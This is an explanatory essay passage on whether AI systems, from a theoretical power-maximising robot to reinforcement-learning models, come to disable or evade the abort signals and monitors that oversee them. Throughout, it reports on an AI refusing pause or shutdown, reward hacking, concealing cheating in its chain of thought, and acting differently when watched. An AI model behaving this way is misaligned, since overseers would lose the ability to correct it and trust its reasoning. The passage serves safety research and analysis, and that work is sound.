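Heitzig and Potham calculate one case with *y* at 100, *x* at 90 and γ at 0.99. A pause then removes ten bits for as long as it lasts, while the button adds only one. The robot enables the pause button only if *p* is below about 1 in 11. It disables the destroy button unless destruction is very unlikely.

Destruction costs more than a pause because it is permanent. Enabling both buttons is better than enabling only the pause button when

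*q* × γ × (1 + (*y* − *x*) × (1 − γ*p*)) < 1 − γ.

With the same figures and a 5% chance of a pause in each step, *q* would have to be below about 1 in 1,000. So the robot keeps each button only if the person is unlikely enough to press it.

Unlike an indifferent agent, this robot can have a reason to repair a broken pause button, because the person has more power with a working one. But the button is again part of what the robot optimises, and the robot can decide that people are better off without the button. Heitzig and Potham admit that the robot might refuse to be destroyed or even paused. They are not sure this would be a fault, since the robot would refuse only when refusing increased human power by their measure.

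That defence is convincing only if the robot's figures are right. In the example, *y* is greater than *x* by assumption, so the robot's activity always helps. In practice, people would be most likely to try to press the button when a robot had started to do harm. If the robot did not recognise the harm, it would expect that a pause was likely and that pausing would lose a lot, and both would be reasons to disable the button. The person would then lose the button when they needed it, as Yudkowsky's user does, although here the robot would have disabled it deliberately.

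Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume that it has a small chance of becoming corrupted and starting to reduce human power. That should make a destroy button more valuable to the robot, because a corrupted robot could do lasting damage if nobody could stop it. But if the designers set the chance of corruption too low, the robot would still disable the button.

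## Whether trained AI systems select against their abort signals

Nobody can build an Outcome Pump, but AI companies train models by selection and attach alarms to the process. The regret button's flaw would carry over if training favours models that keep those alarms from going off.

Much of this training is reinforcement learning. A model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm makes whatever the model did in high-scoring attempts more likely. A monitor, often another model, may also read the attempts and raise a warning when it finds cheating or deception. This warning corresponds to pressing the regret button. It is part of the outcome being optimised if it lowers the score, but initially not if it only alerts a person.

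### The case against the comparison

In the note he added to the essay in May 2024, Yudkowsky objected that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he and MIRI had once expected superintelligent machines to have great difficulty understanding or predicting human values. He wrote that if the essay had been about what AI supposedly cannot do, its central example would have used an AI. He said its point was the algorithmic complexity of human values, meaning how long a complete description of them would have to be. He thinks this matters to AI because it affects how much people would have to get a superintelligence to want. The argument was already under way when he added the note. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* had linked to the essay in October 2023.

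The note is a good reason not to cite the burning building example as evidence about trained systems. But it doesn't mention the regret button, and the arithmetic of missed regrets applies to any process that meets its conditions, whatever the essay was about.

Training may not meet them, because it learns only from attempts the model has made, while the pump chooses among all the futures that physics allows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt has a 1 in a billion chance of producing a kind of cheating no monitor would notice. If nothing else passed the test, the pump would find it every time, but a training run of ten million attempts would have only about a 1% chance of containing it even once.

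In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) disputes a different assumption, that a model trained with rewards will come to seek reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, it would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza and receive no reward. Many people expect very capable trained models to be reward optimisers, and Turner strongly disagrees. In 2023 he added that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly from scores without planning through a model of the world. The writer gwern disagreed with Turner, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target* discusses that exchange and asks for proofs or experiments that would show how broad the range is.

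If Turner is right, penalising a model for warnings does not necessarily give it the goal of preventing them. That weakens the prediction that it will behave like the maximiser that jammed its button. But the beam fell even though the Outcome Pump had no motive either. Similarly, training could make unflagged cheating more common even if the model has no information that a monitor exists.

### How a penalty can favour missed faults

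Yudkowsky argued in 2022, without using the pump, that the problem carries over to trained AI systems. He said that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly favours better thoughts and partly favours bad ones that are harder to detect. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) quotes the passage, which includes the sentence "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

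For example, suppose a model works honestly in 90% of its attempts and cheats in the other 10%, and the monitor misses 1% of the cheating. Unflagged cheating then makes up 0.1% of all attempts. If the algorithm ignores every flagged attempt, cheating falls from 10% to about 0.1% of the attempts the model learns from.

The pump selects from a fixed base distribution, but training changes the model after each round, so the attempts that survive one round affect how likely similar attempts are in the next. If cheating scores no better than honest work, honest attempts continue to outnumber unflagged cheating by 900 to 1. If cheating scores a little better, and each round multiplies its odds relative to honest work by 1.1, unflagged cheating would be as common as honest work after about 71 rounds. Without a monitor, cheating would reach that point after about 23 rounds, so the missed-regret limit,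 a factor of 100 here, delays it by 48 rounds.

This calculation assumes that flagged and unflagged cheating are separate habits, but they may not be separate in a neural network. A penalty for obvious cheating might teach the network to work honestly everywhere, or only to avoid the kind of cheating that gets flagged. Arithmetic can't show which of these a model is likely to learn, and much of the dispute about transfer is over that question.

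Researchers disagree about what to do in the meantime. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants developers to train only on a model's outputs, and never on what their tools show about how it produced them, because developers rely on those tools to detect misbehaviour. John Wentworth objects to training on outputs too. He thinks training on people's ratings rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to find.

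Neel Nanda answers that all training pushes a model towards some stand-in for what developers want, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow this for behaviour but forbid it for a model's internal workings. Bronson Schoen replies that developers need a detector they have not trained on. If they train on behaviour, they can still check the reasoning that led to it, and if they train on the reasoning, they can still check the internal activity behind it. If they train on the internal activity and stop seeing bad behaviour, they may have lost the ability to see it. Nanda responds that there are many ways to examine a model's internals, and that one may keep working when another breaks. They are arguing about how often two safeguards fail together, which also determined the value of a second operator at the burning building.

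### Training on a detector and testing with it

A developer can also leave a detector out of training and use it only to test the finished model. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, MacDermott (2025) argues that this is a different kind of selection from training against the detector, not just a weaker one.

MacDermott imagines a list of ideas for training an aligned AI, one that does what its developers intend. Only 10% of the ideas work. A test passes 90% of the aligned models and fails 90% of the misaligned ones, but each misaligned model that fails is a tiny adjustment away from one that passes. If developers penalise failure during training, he expects the model they get to be aligned only 10% of the time, as if there had been no test, because training would make that adjustment. He admits this is an intuition about how training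 behaves, not a mathematical result.

The developers could instead save the test for the end, throw away any model that fails, and try another idea. Out of 1,000 models, 90 aligned ones and 90 misaligned ones would then pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

MacDermott compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first person to succeed does speak French. Bob puts up a poster offering the money to anyone who can say the sentence in French, and the first passer-by looks up the translation.

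The Outcome Pump uses Alice's method, which improves the odds of a good result ninefold in MacDermott's example. Developers who train on the detector may get no improvement at all, so the burning building illustrates the better way to use a detector.

Discarding models until one passes still selects for faults the detector misses. The detector would miss 10% of misaligned models overall, but any misaligned model that passes is one it missed. Repeating the same test on those models is unlikely to reveal much unless its result varies between runs.

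The 50% also depends on the ideas succeeding or failing independently. A reader of MacDermott's post expected them to be strongly correlated, because many ideas would work if alignment is easy and almost none would if it is hard. Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of the ideas work or that none do. The average is still 10%, but the number of failures before the first pass now matters.

| Models that failed before the first pass | Chance the passing model is aligned if ideas are independent | Chance if they succeed or fail together |
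|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 50% | 34% |
| 10 | 50% | 19% |
| 20 | 50% | 3% |

A long run of failures suggests that none of the ideas work, so the model that finally passes is likely to be a misaligned one that the test failed to catch. Developers who always kept going until a model passed would end up with an aligned one about 35% of the time. They would do better to count the failures and set a limit, like an Outcome Pump user who decides in advance how many times to roll back time.

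MacDermott accepts that the real numbers may be much worse than his. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment to only 2%. He also notes that earlier test scores usually influence what developers try next, which creates some selection against the test. He thinks this does much less damage than training on the test directly, since machine learning researchers routinely keep separate validation data and find it useful.

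One reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, rejects a sharp division between training measures and testing measures. Almost any training objective already correlates somewhat with alignment, so developers have to choose which measures to train on and which to keep for testing. Training on a measure may raise the share of good models, which saves retraining, but developers can then no longer rely on that measure to judge how well they did.

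### Experiments on monitored training

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes a study that Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published in March 2025. They trained a model on coding tasks where it could pass the tests without writing a correct program. A monitor read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for signs of this cheating, and training penalised any signs it found. The model kept cheating but stopped making it obvious in its reasoning. For that monitor, the result was close to MacDermott's pessimistic guess.

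Josh Levy objected that the monitor could read the model's reasoning but could not see its code edits or other actions. The researchers had restricted the monitor deliberately, to isolate the effect of training pressure on the reasoning, and they acknowledged that a monitor would more naturally see everything. Levy argued that the restriction made concealment the easiest thing to learn, and that a model whose actions were also monitored might have found it easier to solve the problem honestly.

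Some other experiments support him. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises three of them, although its author relied on a language model for the details of the set-ups. In an Anthropic study, researchers trained a model to hide faults in code. Reasoning helped the model do better against a monitor that saw only the code, and against one that also saw the reasoning. When the model faced both monitors at once, reasoning no longer helped it succeed without alerting a monitor.

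Researchers at FAR, an AI safety organisation, added a lie detector to a training method in which human raters preferred lies that went undetected. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, the model learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When the detector caught more than about 80%, the model lied less than 25% of the time.

The missed-regret limit alone would not predict such a large change. If the share of missed lies falls from 30% to 20%, the most a detector can multiply the odds of honesty by rises from 3.3 to 5. In the experiment, those odds rose at least seventeenfold. This looks more like the behaviour of a maximiser, which switches completely to honesty once lying has a lower expected score. A maximiser that cannot disable the alarm may be easier to deter than the pump, which never responds to a deterrent.

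FAR's researchers found that the model also stayed honest with a weaker detector when they strongly penalised it for moving away from its original, honest behaviour. In a later study of coding tasks, concealment did appear, but training produced honest models when both this penalty and the detector's penalty were large enough. Keeping a model close to its original behaviour limits selection in much the same way as a quantilizer does, so these results give some support to the view that the button fails only when selection is strong, although they require a model that is honest to begin with.

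Kaufmann and colleagues, in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, offer a way to predict which result will occur. They divide the reward into one part that depends on the final output and another that depends on the chain of thought. The two conflict when the best-scoring output requires reasoning that the second part penalises the model for writing down. In the models they trained, conflicting rewards made the reasoning less useful to a monitor, although such rewards were also hard to optimise. They predicted that unrelated rewards would do no harm and that aligned rewards would help.

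In the burning building example, the distance score conflicts with what the user wants, because an explosion would score well but the user would regret it. If the rescue that scored best were also the one the user liked best, there would be little pressure to keep the regret button from being pressed. Penalising an AI for untidy reasoning may therefore be much less risky than penalising it for admitting to a shortcut that earns points.

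### Accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026 OpenAI found that some of its graders had access to the chain of thought of models in training. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, these graders scored 1.5% of the trajectories, or recorded attempts, for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* adds that this mistake went unnoticed for a long time, and that a separate one affected a smaller number of Opus 4.6's episodes near the end of its training.

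OpenAI looked for damage and found none it could measure. The graders gave similar scores whether or not they could see the reasoning. A score for how well a monitor can use the chain of thought stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the error, and the score did not change. OpenAI did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood's reviewer, who saw a draft of OpenAI's findings, thought the findings removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern was about rare events. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories and a grader penalised only those, that would be about 15 trajectories in a million overall, too few to show up in the comparison of graders. Training might still teach the model to leave the goal out of its reasoning without changing the general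 score. The reviewer thought it plausible but unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 3%, that the accident had caused models to suppress such evidence.

OpenAI's other experiments didn't substantially change the measured properties of the models' reasoning, even though nearly all had more affected samples than any released model. But a model might stop mentioning rare goals before those properties changed, and the reviewer wanted experiments to test for this. Such tests matter most for an abort signal, because a monitor can perform well on average while losing the few warnings that people most need. Similarly, the regret button can work after 99% of ejections and fail after every nuclear explosion.

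A model that had stopped mentioning such a goal might still reveal its plans if it tried to do damage, because it would probably have to reason about how to do it. The reviewer therefore expected the accident to reduce developers' early evidence of misalignment more than their ability to catch harmful actions.

Hiding the reasoning from graders does not fully isolate it from training. Redwood's reviewer pointed out that training on outputs alone can also change the chain of thought, and that models trained on an earlier model's outputs may inherit its faults. The reviewer thought either effect might well matter more than the small amount of accidental grading.

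OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found signs of a similar problem when it measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they write. Models that were better at predicting text before further training, and models with some changes of architecture, reasoned better without writing. Reinforcement learning and training data generated by other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. Both abilities only imperfectly indicate how hard a model is to monitor, but the researchers concluded that monitoring will become harder as models become more intelligent. If so, monitors will miss a larger share of faults even if nobody penalises warnings.

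### What a finished model pursues

These experiments concern what training makes more common. Whether a finished model tries to keep its monitors from raising warnings is a separate question, though evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other. To show that training selects against a warning, researchers need to compare training with and without the penalty, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4 Instant. They can conclude that the model itself is trying to prevent warnings only if it gives up something else to do so, or behaves differently when it believes it is being watched.

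Turner makes a similar distinction in a later defence of his essay. Language models often "reward hack", for example by writing the expected answers to a test directly into a program. He argues that this almost always means finding an unintended solution to a task, and does not show that a model is searching for whatever would maximise its reward. On his account, the cheating in OpenAI's 2025 study would be evidence about selection, but only weak evidence about the model's goals.

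Some evidence suggests that finished models respond to being watched. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of behavioural tests. Such a response makes testing less reliable, whether or not a penalty on warnings caused it. If it raised the share of misaligned models that pass MacDermott's test from 10% to 30%, the chance that a passing model is aligned would fall from 50% to 25%.

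In March 2026 research on whether models can control their chain of thought, OpenAI described the models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. It warned that evaluations could overestimate models' safety if the models learned to change their reasoning when they detected monitoring.

### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

OpenAI has since proposed rules that keep this signal out of the score. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that, under the guidelines, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning.

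The same guidelines recommend tuning graders to penalise models that try to exploit their test environments. A caught exploit lowers the model's score, but an incriminating sentence in its reasoning should not. This division is reasonable if the reasoning can reveal exploits that the graders miss. It would work less well if penalising exploits also changed the reasoning, as Redwood's reviewer feared.

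OpenAI also recommends a live monitor that can pause a run before a model does harm. If, instead of investigating a pause, people restarted the run until nothing triggered the alarm, the retry calculation from the previous section would apply, with a new version of the model in place of a new future.

By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described monitorability checks during training and before release, and a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next. The company also keeps frontier models off the live internet during training and has teams of its strongest models test the barriers. These measures can limit the damage when a monitor misses something, and the monitorability checks give some idea of how often that happens.

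Outside researchers will soon examine some of this. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess the claim that "Training did not incentivize subversion" separately from the claims that models have not attempted subversion during internal use and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans to publish its conclusions and list the questions it could not assess, though OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence.
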